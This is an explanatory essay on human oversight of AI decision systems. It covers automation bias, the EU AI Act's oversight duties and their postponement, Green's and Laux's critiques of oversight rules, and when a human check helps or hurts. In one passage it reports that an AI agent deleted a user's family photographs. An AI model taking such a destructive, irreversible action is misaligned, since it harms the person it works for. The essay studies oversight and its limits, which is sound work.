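Explaining a machine's output to operators who don't understand it has had mixed results. TechDispatch describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, some with recommendations from a program. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Bansal and colleagues (2021) also found that explanations can make people rely too much on AI. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance, particularly when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from a right answer.

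These findings may be compatible if explanations help mainly when checking them is easier than redoing the task. A loan officer can easily check "Refused because monthly income is below €1,500" against a payslip, but has nothing to compare with "Employment history contributed 31% of the score". Even an accurate explanation of how a program usually works may not show that the program can't handle a particular case.

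For decisions with serious consequences, some researchers prefer programs simple enough for people to follow from start to finish, such as a short list of rules. These programs are easier to check but may be less accurate on complex tasks.

Training doesn't prevent automation bias, but TechDispatch cites research suggesting that people show less of it if they experience the machine's failures during training. Planted errors provide this experience continually, whereas the effect of a single course before the job starts may wear off.

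### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the work of making oversight possible between the provider and the deployer, according to the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg's summary in Langer and colleagues' report. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must decide which oversight measures are appropriate and either build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Act doesn't require people who use AI privately to oversee it, so these duties wouldn't have applied to Nick Davidov, whose agent deleted his family's photographs.

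Article 14, whose wording appears on the websites of Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal, lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
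- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

The list covers most steps in oversight, but it doesn't set a minimum time per case, a maximum number of cases per person or a minimum share of errors that overseers have to catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias because it falls mainly on providers and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Awareness is also hard to enforce.

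These duties do not apply yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| System | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
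| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exception for existing systems could last a long time. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting these duties. The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where other product laws already protect people equally well, and it may limit some of the Act's requirements there, including those on oversight.

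The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that people working with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The deployer's separate duty to choose trained overseers will be more demanding once it applies.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

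In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that these policies can do harm even when everyone follows them. People mostly can't perform the oversight the policies require, but the presence of a reviewer reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a system it should have rejected. The agency and the provider can then blame the reviewer.

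Suppose a city wants to buy a program that wrongly flags for investigation 20% of the families it assesses. The council agrees only because the city promises that an official will review every case. If the official catches 30% of the mistakes, the city still wrongly investigates 14% of the families. The review spares the other 6%, but without the promise of a review the council wouldn't have bought the program.

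Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence before the agency could adopt the system. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from critics, who usually have to show that oversight has failed after the system is in use.

TechDispatch accepts much of this. It supports evaluation and approval before use, and argues that some systems, such as those that supposedly recognise emotions in job applicants, should be rejected rather than given a human reviewer. It also describes how the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology expected doctors to catch unsafe treatment recommendations, although many had neither the time nor the knowledge to challenge them. That account comes from a blog post and is weak evidence, but the expectation is common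 enough. TechDispatch still keeps human oversight as one safeguard among several and recommends ways to improve it.

The legal scholar Johann Laux (2023) has the same doubts about overseers and proposes rules that take them into account. Laux's "institutionalised distrust" would require organisations to justify their systems, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and limit each body's powers. People affected could go to court, and organisations would have to publish the results of tests of their oversight. Laux acknowledges that this wouldn't guarantee safe systems. It could also fail where everyone in an organisation shares a bias, because rotating people with the same views changes little.

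A more practical objection to Green is that requiring proof could keep out a useful program while officials go on making worse decisions by hand. Nobody required proof that those officials were reliable either, so the fair comparison is with the current process. An agency could make that comparison with a few hundred test cases before buying anything, which is a modest burden for a system that will be used to judge thousands of families. It is harder to prove that people can handle rare emergencies, although simulators allow some testing.

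The AI Act only partly meets Green's objection. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, and it puts duties on providers before they sell the system. But a deployer doesn't have to publish how many errors its overseers catch, so the public may still have to trust that the safeguard works.

### Tasks that are safer without a human check

A test may also show that the human check makes the results worse. Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but wrongly overrules a share *w* of the correct cases. The check reduces the number of errors only if

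e × c > (1 − e) × w

If the machine is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches half of its errors, the check helps only if the reviewer wrongly overrules fewer than about one correct case in 200. If the machine is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, the limit drops to one in 2,000, so the reviewer has to become more accurate as the machine improves.

This calculation treats missing an error and wrongly overruling the machine as equally harmful. If missing an error is 100 times as bad, the reviewer in the first example can overrule the machine in half of the cases it gets right and still do more good than harm. So it can make sense to let a person stop a machine that might kill somebody, even if most stops are unnecessary, as long as stopping is safe.

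Stopping an automated system isn't always safe. Leveson and Thomas give the example of pilots who switch off a plane's braking computer while it is correctly preventing a skid. A person also can't approve each brake adjustment, because the wheels would lock before the person answered. Crootof and colleagues (2023, cited in TechDispatch) warn that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", for instance when a slow human check removes the advantage of a machine's speed.

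People can still oversee a process without checking each decision. Engineers can test a braking computer beforehand, and managers can decide where and how fast a self-driving car may drive. Officials can hear appeals against a program's decisions, and could find some of the mistakes that nobody appeals by checking regular samples. Before dropping a human check, an organisation should compare the number and severity of errors with and without it, because a reviewer who catches few mistakes may be catching the worst ones.
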